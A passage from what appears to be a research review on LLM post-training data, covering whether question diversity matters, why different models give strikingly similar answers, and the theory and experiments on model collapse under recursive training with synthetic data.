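| DeepMath-103K | 15.4 | 25.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 14.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 14.0 | 25.0 |

DAPO++ came first at both sizes, but its 0.3-point lead over DAPO at 8B is no evidence that breadth helps. In a separate comparison in the same paper, decontaminated DAPO also reached 29.6, and recalculating the averages from the seven scores to two decimal places puts it slightly ahead of DAPO++, at 29.60 to 29.57. Two results for what appears to be the same DAPO data therefore differ by as much as DAPO++ was supposed to improve on DAPO. Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show how much scores vary by chance.

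Another result suggests that chance may play a substantial role. Removing leaked benchmark items from DeepScaleR raised the 8B model's average from 24.4% to 26.1% and its AIME 2024 score from 16.9% to 23.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the leaked items were noisy or hard to learn from, which is possible. But one would not normally expect removing test questions from the training data to raise a test score by 6.5 points, so variation between runs may well have contributed.

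Even a large, repeatable advantage for DAPO++ could have come from better-chosen difficulty rather than a wider range of questions. The team left out multiple-choice questions and selected problems that a model could solve after reinforcement learning but not before. They also did not measure whether DAPO++ was more diverse than DAPO.

The gap between DAPO and the other existing datasets is more convincing, at over three points for the 8B model. DAPO has far fewer questions than OpenR1-Math-220k, which came last. However, each run lasted only 500 steps with a batch size of 128. If each batch held 128 questions, no model could see more than 64,000, and most of OpenR1-Math-220k went unused. The comparison therefore does not test how useful the full dataset would be in longer training.

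GPQA, which lies outside mathematics, shows no consistent benefit from the Stack Exchange problems either. The 1.7B model got its best GPQA score, 41.7%, with DeepMath-103K, which contains most of these problems, compared with 35.9% with DAPO++. The 8B model scored lower with DeepMath-103K (47.0%) than with DAPO++ (55.4%).

### A smaller mixture with the same range

Dataset builders can also remove examples while trying to preserve the range of tasks. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) did this with two large general datasets, the Tulu 3 mixture and SmolTalk. Tulu is mostly single questions, with a strong emphasis on mathematics and code, while 70% of SmolTalk is longer conversations. The researchers had a Llama model label each example with its task type and rate the quality of the instruction and response, then used the labels to select examples from both datasets.

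Djuhera and colleagues first tried this on random samples of about 100,000 examples from each dataset. Selecting only for quality left about 80,000 examples and unintentionally changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information fell to 12%, compared with 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. They suspected that this had hurt instruction following, so they relaxed the quality thresholds and restored 3,000 examples from the categories that had shrunk.

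This was a direct attempt to repair narrowing caused by a filter, and it had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.8 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on HumanEval but lost 0.4 on IF-Eval, the main target of the repair. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B gained 3.3 points on IF-Eval. Llama's average over all 14 benchmarks rose only from 48.3% to 48.6%, still below the 48.9% from the random SmolTalk sample.

Applied to the full datasets, the method produced TuluTalk, with 808,000 examples. That is 14% fewer than Tulu and 23% fewer than SmolTalk.

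| Model | Tulu | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |

TuluTalk beat the better of its two parents by between 0.2 and 0.5 points on all five models. Any one of these gaps could be chance, but the consistency makes a small real improvement plausible. (The published results for Llama and SmolLM2 list identical scores for two different benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR. For Llama, the reported averages only work out if the GPQA scores are lower than those printed, so the mistake seems to be in the table and not in the averages.)

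Removing 14% of the examples was unlikely to hurt the model much. Llama scored 48.07% with 100,000 Tulu examples and 50.32% with all 939,000, a gain of about 0.7 points for each doubling. On that trend, cutting 939,000 examples to 808,000 would lower the score by about 0.15 points. The improvement over Tulu probably came more from combining two datasets with different strengths and choosing better examples than from the smaller size.

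### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from testing models on the subject they trained on. In Guha and colleagues' experiments on question sources, training in one subject transferred unevenly to others. The table shows one of the best question sources in each subject, with the same number of examples and the same teacher.

| Source of questions | Code | Mathematics | Science |
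|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReasoning (programming contests) | 27.5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 12.4 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
| Organic chemistry textbooks | 8.4 | 52.1 | 45.3 |

The model did as well on the science benchmarks after training on mathematics questions as it did after training on chemistry questions, but mathematics questions were a poor substitute for coding questions. A loss of variety in mathematics could therefore go unnoticed in an average over mathematics and science, while the loss of all coding questions would be obvious in a coding test. Similarly, Mistral-7B's weakness at following instructions was visible only on IF-Eval.

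Guha and colleagues also set some benchmarks aside until they had finished designing their dataset. On one of these, a mathematics competition from February 2025, their model scored 42.7%, compared with 25.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields, their model scored 10.2% and DeepSeek's scored 12.4%. Both of these scores are very low, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the large gains in mathematics extend to expert knowledge in general.

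A second explanation is that post-training can either bring out a skill the base model already has or teach it something new. A few examples may be enough to make a pretrained model use a skill reliably, but they cannot cover everything it hasn't learned. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition mainly brings out existing abilities. They trained Olmo3-7B on solutions with wrong final answers, and after 16 passes it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% after training on correct solutions. The model is unlikely to have learned the right answers from these examples, but it could have learned how to reason at length. The wrong solutions may also have come from harder, more instructive problems.

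Reinforcement learning on single sources suggests the same. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on 22 collections, including one made up of leaked benchmark problems. Training on only 1,829 arithmetic word problems raised the model's average over eight benchmarks from 15.5% to 20.0%, compared with 19.6% for nearly 300,000 olympiad problems and 19.8% for 97,000 Stack Exchange problems. With the same batch size as before, the model would have seen each arithmetic problem about 35 times but only a fraction of the olympiad problems. However, training on GSM8K, another set of elementary problems, reduced the average to 7.6%.

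In the median run, the average score rose by almost five points. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts (four or 32, depending on the benchmark) rose by only about two points, from 35.7% to roughly 37.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. A wide range of questions would matter less for this kind of improvement than for learning new methods. Zhang and colleagues' small GPT-2 models, by contrast, had to learn how to apply a rule from the training examples.

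A model can also score well on a benchmark because its training data and the benchmark have a common origin, even when they share no problems. OpenMathInstruct-2 was built partly from the MATH training problems, and MATH-500, one of the three mathematics benchmarks in the source experiments by Guha and colleagues, is a selection of test problems from the same collection. Their filter for similar items could remove copies but not the shared style and range of topics.

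In one single-source run, Huang and colleagues trained the 1.7B model only on problems from the AMC and AIME competitions, after removing multiple-choice questions. It averaged 16.4% on the seven benchmarks used to compare datasets, compared with 15.7% when trained on DAPO++, which draws on more sources. Three of the seven benchmarks are themselves AMC or AIME exams, and the AMC and AIME data did better on all three. DAPO++ did better on three of the other four.

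## Does training on the same teachers make models' answers alike?

Post-training makes a model's answers more alike, and models from different companies often give the same answer to an open question. It is much less certain how much of this comes from shared teachers. In the most relevant experiment, a model that learned from two teachers had lost more variety after fine-tuning than one that went on to learn from broader sources, but the two ended up about equally narrow. Base models also seem to favour many of the common answers before any post-training.

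A model can be repetitive without resembling other models. For example, one model might always write about lighthouses and another always about dragons. A shared teacher could cause both repetition and resemblance by making all its students' answers more like its own. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning several base models on one teacher's answers and several more on answers from different teachers, then comparing how similar the models' answers are within each group. Instead, they have mostly compared finished models, followed single models through their training stages and searched training data for words that models overuse.

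### How similar are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models, and described 25 in detail, on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average cosine similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o reached 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination with synthetic data might explain the similarity between models, but did not test either explanation.

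In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they will score much higher even if they express different ideas.

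To find out how much higher, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. They looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the team separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for answers to the same request, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but its size is uncertain, partly because the chart behind the 61.2% seems to count requests by their average similarity rather than individual pairs.

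The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as forming two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label 2,150 answers from the original models, and found that 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated than it suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried 12 topics with 15 newer models. Time was one of the least varied, so most of the other topics would have made the models look less alike.

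Apparently in response to Schaeffer and colleagues, the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording they quote. It describes the clusters as visible regions on a two-dimensional map and acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline. It still does not compare the models with people.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the dispute about embeddings by asking models for single words. In it, 105 models from more than 20 labs responded to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. For 28 of the prompts, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. "Oak" accounted for 95% of the trees. When the prompt asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

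Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates surveyed around 2004 on 20 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named an oak as their first tree. About 14% named "orange" as their first fruit, compared with 3 of 828 model answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many items as they could and Parikh used only the first. The categories also tend to have an obvious typical member. Even so, these differences don't easily explain the size of the gap in 14 of the categories, where the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with each model counted once, and 8.9 for people.

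### Following Olmo 3 through post-training

Most companies do not publish their training data, so finished models give little evidence of what made them alike. But the Allen Institute for AI released the training data for Olmo 3, along with a saved version of the model, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 of these checkpoints, all with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that include summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The main measure is semantic diversity, the average cosine distance between those answers, which is close to 0 when they all mean the same thing.

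The checkpoints belong to three lines. For the Think line, the developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct line, they used about 2.2 million examples from broader sources, including several GPT models, and left out the reasoning traces. Both lines then went through preference training and RLVR. For the third line, RL-Zero, the developers skipped fine-tuning and preference training and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

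The table shows how each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's level and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The researchers attribute the large early loss in the Think line to similarity between the two teachers' responses rather than overlap between prompts. If they are right, a dataset with very diverse instructions could still produce a repetitive model. They argue that this explanation fits a larger loss in Think than in Instruct across all 15 tasks, but in their detailed results, the Instruct line lost more during SFT on IF-Eval and WildBench, a set of real user requests.

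A more serious problem is that the Instruct line started from the Think checkpoint, which had already learned from the two teachers, rather than from the base model. Training on the broader second dataset then raised its diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. This is good evidence that retraining on that dataset can restore diversity, but it doesn't show how much diversity a base model would keep if it learned only from that dataset. It could be more than 62% if some effects of the first round of training remained in the Instruct line.

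The two datasets differ in more than their teachers. Instruct's data includes examples of calling software functions, and its responses go straight to the answer. Any of these differences could affect variety. The researchers leave a direct test of data composition to future work.

By the end of post-training, the initial difference had disappeared. Preference training removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. The researchers conclude that data composition influences when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how narrow it ends up. Their abstract makes a considerably stronger claim, that data composition determines the collapse.

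RL-Zero kept far more variety but improved much less. Its four main versions answered between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero may have kept much of its variety because it changed so little from the base model.

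The loss of diversity is mostly in meaning rather than wording. On a story-writing task, phrase diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

Some loss of variety is desirable. Suppose a base model answers a problem 16 times and makes eight different mistakes. A better model that always gets it right will seem less diverse, even if it uses just as many correct methods. To separate the loss of wrong answers from a loss of variety among correct ones, the researchers also measured diversity among correct answers alone, on six tasks that a program can check.

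The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column, calculated from the published values, gives the drop among correct answers as a share of the drop among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
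| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On most of these tasks, more than half of the loss is real narrowing. The paper reports somewhat lower shares for IF-Eval and most of the mathematics, and only 38% for MBPP. Since 38% is 100% minus 62%, the researchers may have swapped the two parts.

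The split is also not entirely clear. A problem counts towards the correct-answer score only if the model solved it at least twice, so the base model's score comes from the easier problems. This matters most for HumanEval, where the base model solved very few problems (the paper gives its success rate as 18% in one place and 1.6% in another), so the 10% figure is weak evidence.

Real narrowing makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy that works only if the answers differ. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think was still much more accurate overall, so losing variety was worthwhile on this task. The loss is harder to justify on questions about values, where people disagree for good reasons. On PRISM, a collection of such questions, both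 lines lost 78% of their semantic diversity.

### What base models already prefer

If a base model already tends towards one answer, fine-tuning could make that tendency visible regardless of which teacher supplied the examples. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that this is the main reason models give similar answers. They tested this with metaphors, which have a simple form, by tracking what each metaphor compared its subject to.

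In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors from Claude, none of which involved the topics to be tested. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of five topics. For time, nostalgia, doubt and language, it used one image clearly more often than any other, though none of these images appeared in the 30 metaphors. Its answers for hope were more varied. The model therefore learned from a teacher, but did not learn from it which images to use.

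Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most often, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model then wrote. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up implausible food images at all. After training on an example comparing time to a sandwich, it still used a river in 48% of its metaphors for time.

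Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one, and infer that more diverse SFT data might not directly solve the problem. Their results don't support such a strong conclusion, because the model did learn the implausible metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times, in less than 1% of a training set of about 1,000 examples. A teacher model that generates hundreds of thousands of responses could easily repeat the same metaphor often enough to pass it on. They acknowledge that they tested only one base model in this way and did not test broad changes to the fine-tuning data.

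They also found that base models strongly favour certain metaphors before any fine-tuning. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often chose a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language. For nostalgia, each model had a different most common choice (a time machine, a blanket or a ghost). Pretraining can therefore make each model repetitive without making different models choose the same metaphors.

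Teachers may influence base models too, because pretraining data can include text written by chatbots. Qwen3 became repetitive with less prompting than the others, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining may have included more instruction-style text.

Parikh reached a similar result with one-word answers, using models whose developers had released versions from intermediate stages of training. The table shows how often the model at each stage gave the answer most common among the 105 models.

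| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT brought by far the largest change, partly because base models often continue the text instead of answering the question. To get around that, Parikh gave each base model a list of about six popular answers per category and measured which one it assigned the highest probability. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest model, SFT did not raise this share, but mostly shifted more probability to an answer that the model already ranked first.

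These results are compatible with teachers influencing the answers. A base model's preferences can determine which answers become common, while the fine-tuning data affects how much those answers displace others. In the Olmo 3 experiment, both lines started from the same base model, but different data changed how much variety remained after SFT.

### Tracing favourite words to the training data

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, started with words that models overuse and looked for them in the training data. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 20,000 stories in response to simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and half of the stories featured a lighthouse.

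The researchers then searched published novels and Olmo 3's training data for the same words. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The models were clearly not copying the mix of stories in their data. Hamilton and Mimno chose these words because they were common in the generated stories, so some gap was inevitable, but not a several-hundredfold gap.

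The name Elara is the best evidence here of influence from model-written data. It is almost absent from novels and rare in pretraining fiction, but about 90 times as common in post-training fiction. Earlier models probably wrote many of those post-training stories and passed on a name they already used often.

The 11 words also became more common at later stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Preference training may reward stories with these words, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each pair. If the rejected responses contained the words just as often, the training would not have favoured them. The researchers speculate that models learn to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, which are both common in the post-training stories, and write about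 harmless lighthouse keepers instead.

Another possibility is that few of the training stories answer a request as open as "Write a story". Many are fan fiction, where the request determines the characters. When a request leaves the characters up to the model, a few hundred stories with freely chosen characters could influence its answer more than tens of thousands of others.

The common answer "serendipity" is similarly rare in the data. Parikh found it in 395 of Olmo's 2.15 million SFT examples, or about one in 5,400. Olmo 3.1 32B never gave the word before SFT and gave it 14% of the time afterwards. The rate then fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning, so these stages do not always reinforce a common answer. The smaller Olmo model never produced the word in 50 attempts at any stage.

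Word frequency in ordinary text explains even less. Parikh calculated that if models chose answers according to how common each word is, the top answer's average share would be 12%, compared with the observed 63%.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all current models were probably trained on preference data containing their 11 words. That would help explain why the companies' models agree, but the researchers could trace only Olmo's data. The other three companies may have used the same public datasets or trained on text from one another's models, or their models may have arrived at lighthouses independently.

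### Do related models resemble each other more?

If shared training makes answers alike, models from the same family should agree on more than the obvious answers. Parikh tested this with rarer answers, comparing the models with a simulation in which they shared only a general tendency towards common or uncommon answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, compared with about 43 in the simulation. Shared training therefore seems to make answers somewhat more alike, but models in a family may share a base model and many other design choices as well as their teachers, and this test cannot separate those influences.

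Poetry shows how different model families can be. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but other habits were specific to one family. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". On average, poems of the same form and topic shared more words when they came from one model than when they came from different models.

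Models therefore agree most when the request asks for little more than a choice, such as naming a tree. In longer texts, each model family also has its own habits. If shared teachers make models' answers alike, models taught by the same teacher should have the same unusual habits, but Matthews and Hamilton did not group their models by teacher.

### Is the missing variety lost or only suppressed?

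Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they use so little of the vocabulary they have. Even the model with the least varied rhymes rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs. But the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. The human collection is much smaller, which affects the comparison. A larger collection includes more rare pairs, so its top 1% contains more pairs.

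The large vocabularies show that models can still use rare words after post-training. But each model received about 70,000 different prompts, and a haiku about prison will use words that one about spring would not. The result does not show that a model would use as wide a vocabulary when answering the same request repeatedly. Matthews and Hamilton also tested only post-trained models, so they could not measure the base models' vocabularies.

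Two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and V3.2, allow a more direct comparison because they share a base model. With the same requested settings, V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. Later training can evidently make a model's answers more varied again. When Parikh asked both models for their most probable answer, the difference in how unusual their answers were shrank to about a third of its size. Most of the added variety came from V3.2 choosing less likely answers more often, rather than from its most likely answers being different.

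Rewording the request can also bring back some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled.

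In the detailed results of *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, semantic diversity rose on all three summarisation tasks when Think models answered without first reasoning. This contradicts the paper's claim that suppressing reasoning never restored the models' variety. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also became much worse, winning 12.5% of comparisons with human-written references instead of 38.2%, so some of the recovered variety probably came from errors returning.

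Asking directly for something different also has limits. When Parikh asked 44 models to name a fruit, they gave only four different answers. When asked for an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different answers, but 44% of the responses were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

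## Does repeated reuse lead to model collapse?

There is little evidence that reusing public datasets causes model collapse. The strongest predictions of collapse apply when each model learns only from the output of the one before it, and builders of post-training datasets rarely work that way. They usually get answers from a stronger teacher model and take questions from collections that stay online. A loop in which a model writes its own questions is riskier, but in the most relevant experiment, overall scores hardly changed after five rounds.

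Model collapse requires losses of variety that carry over from one generation to the next and grow. A model can lose much of its variety in a single round of fine-tuning, as Olmo 3 did, but that alone does not count as collapse.

### How a rare task disappears

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 instructions and one of them, or 0.1%, asks for a proof by induction. A model learns the mix of tasks perfectly and writes 1,000 new instructions. The probability that none of them asks for such a proof is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does and the next model trains only on the new instructions, it will have no example of the task, and neither will any later model in the chain.

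Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly such losses build up when each round replaces the last. If a task has λ examples in the original dataset, the probability that it has vanished after *k* rounds is approximately

exp(−λ*g*ₖ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₖ).

The table applies this formula to tasks with one, five and ten examples.

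| Original examples | Gone after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10% | 42% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 0.9% | 18% |

A task's chance of disappearing depends on how many examples it has, not on the size of the dataset. A task with one example among a million instructions also has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round if the model writes a million new ones.

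This calculation assumes that each model generates tasks in proportion to their share of its training data. After ten rounds, induction proofs survive in only 16% of runs, with about six examples on average in those runs. Their expected share across all runs stays at 0.1% throughout, because growth in the surviving runs offsets their loss in the others. A real model that generates common tasks disproportionately often would lose the rare ones faster.

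Keeping the original data changes the outcome. Suppose each new batch of 1,000 instructions is added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. If the first batch has no induction proofs, the combined dataset still has one among its 2,000 instructions, so the second batch has a 39% chance of including the task. The chance that the first ten batches all miss it is about 5%, and even then the original example remains in the training data.

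### Training only on the last model's output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

They prove that both must eventually happen in simple cases. A model that resamples from a list of items ends up with a single item, and a model that repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own samples ends up with a curve of zero width. The proofs assume that every round has the same number of samples and uses only data from the round before. Real models also make errors because they may be unable to represent the data exactly and because training is imperfect.

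The researchers also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from those articles, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text noticeably worse when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of it in each generation.

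This experiment resembles re-answering more than the theory does, because the models always continued passages from the original articles. The prompts did not drift, but the models still got worse because each was trained on text containing its predecessor's mistakes. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. The text-generation method may have contributed, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so favoured common patterns.

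### Keeping the earlier data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared accumulating data with replacing it. Their mathematical model is a linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs. This setup is close to re-answering a dataset, because the inputs stay fixed and each fitted model supplies new answers to them, with some random noise.

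If each round's answers replace the previous ones, every round adds the same amount of error. After *n* rounds the error is *n* times that of the first model, which had learned from real answers. If all the answers accumulate, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data at that point. Because the error is squared, its noise then contributes 1/*i*², and the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

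which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The researchers also considered an intermediate case, where a larger, purely synthetic dataset replaces the old one each round. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's.

| Rounds | Replacing the data | Replacing it with ever larger datasets | Accumulating the data |
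|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column rises slowly but without limit. This fits a more general proof by Xu and colleagues, described in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The proof shows that without the original data, errors keep adding up unless the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

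Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With replacement, the models predicted held-out stories worse each round, and after eight rounds one model's output included the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the models predicted held-out stories as well as before or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories, so access to the first dataset protected these models even though humans had not written it.

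Rare content can disappear even when average error is limited. In a similar experiment with generated faces, accumulating the data preserved broad differences between faces, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The limit of π²/6 also allows 64% more error than the first model had. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can be worse than one trained on the real data alone.

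### Mixing in flawed answers

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic. It concludes that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, and that adding more data with the same proportion of synthetic data does not help.

Their theory also uses linear regression, but it needs only one round. Part of the training data has correct answers apart from random noise, and the rest comes from a source whose answers are consistently off. With a very large dataset, the random errors average out and the consistent ones remain. The remaining error is roughly

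*p*²*D*,

where *p* is the synthetic share of the data and *D* is the average squared difference between the synthetic source's answers and the correct ones.

The formula makes the 1% result less alarming. If half of the data is synthetic, the remaining error is a quarter of what it would be with synthetic data alone, and if 1% is synthetic, the error is one ten-thousandth of that amount. The collapse is called "strong" because more data cannot remove the error, even when it is tiny.

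This is compatible with the work on accumulation because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues count any error that more data cannot remove as collapse.

This theory assumes that the real and synthetic data have the same distribution of questions, so it doesn't address lost tasks. The extra error also disappears if the synthetic answers are right on average. This matters for post-training, where a strong teacher's worked solution may well be more accurate than the forum post or older model's answer it replaces.

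*A Tale of Tails*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), examines how models lose tasks when generated data lacks some of the rare items found in real data. It finds that adding more generated data eventually stops improving the model, and that models can "un-learn" skills. The team confirmed the theory with a model trained on arithmetic and with text from Llama 2. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the paper also concludes that enough real data can prevent the damage. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes from a simple statistical model that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, and that builders who mix synthetic with real data need to limit the amount of synthetic data.

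### Checking the answers

Generated answers can improve a model if enough of the wrong ones are removed. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied the case most like re-answering, where the questions are real and only the answers are synthetic.

In their theory, each question has two possible answers, and a verifier decides which examples to keep. It keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the student learns the task perfectly if the teacher's error rate is below

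1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite if it is above. This amounts to requiring that most of the answers that pass the check are correct. Without a verifier, the limit is an error rate of 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, so even an unreliable check can help a great deal. The sudden switch from perfect to useless depends on having only two answers and unlimited data.

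The researchers also trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was accurate for 60.4% of them. The model's probabilities did not help identify the accurate candidates, since the one it rated most probable was accurate for only 19.2% of the matrices.

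In this experiment and another on summarising news, a student model trained on unchecked answers performed worse than the model that wrote them. When the training answers were suitably selected, the student could outperform that model. A stronger model was not necessarily better at selecting answers. For summaries written by Llama 2, selection by Llama 2 itself worked better than selection by Llama 3.

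Verifying answers maintains their quality but doesn't keep the questions varied, because even a perfect checker would approve a thousand correct solutions to the same problem.

### What counts as collapse?

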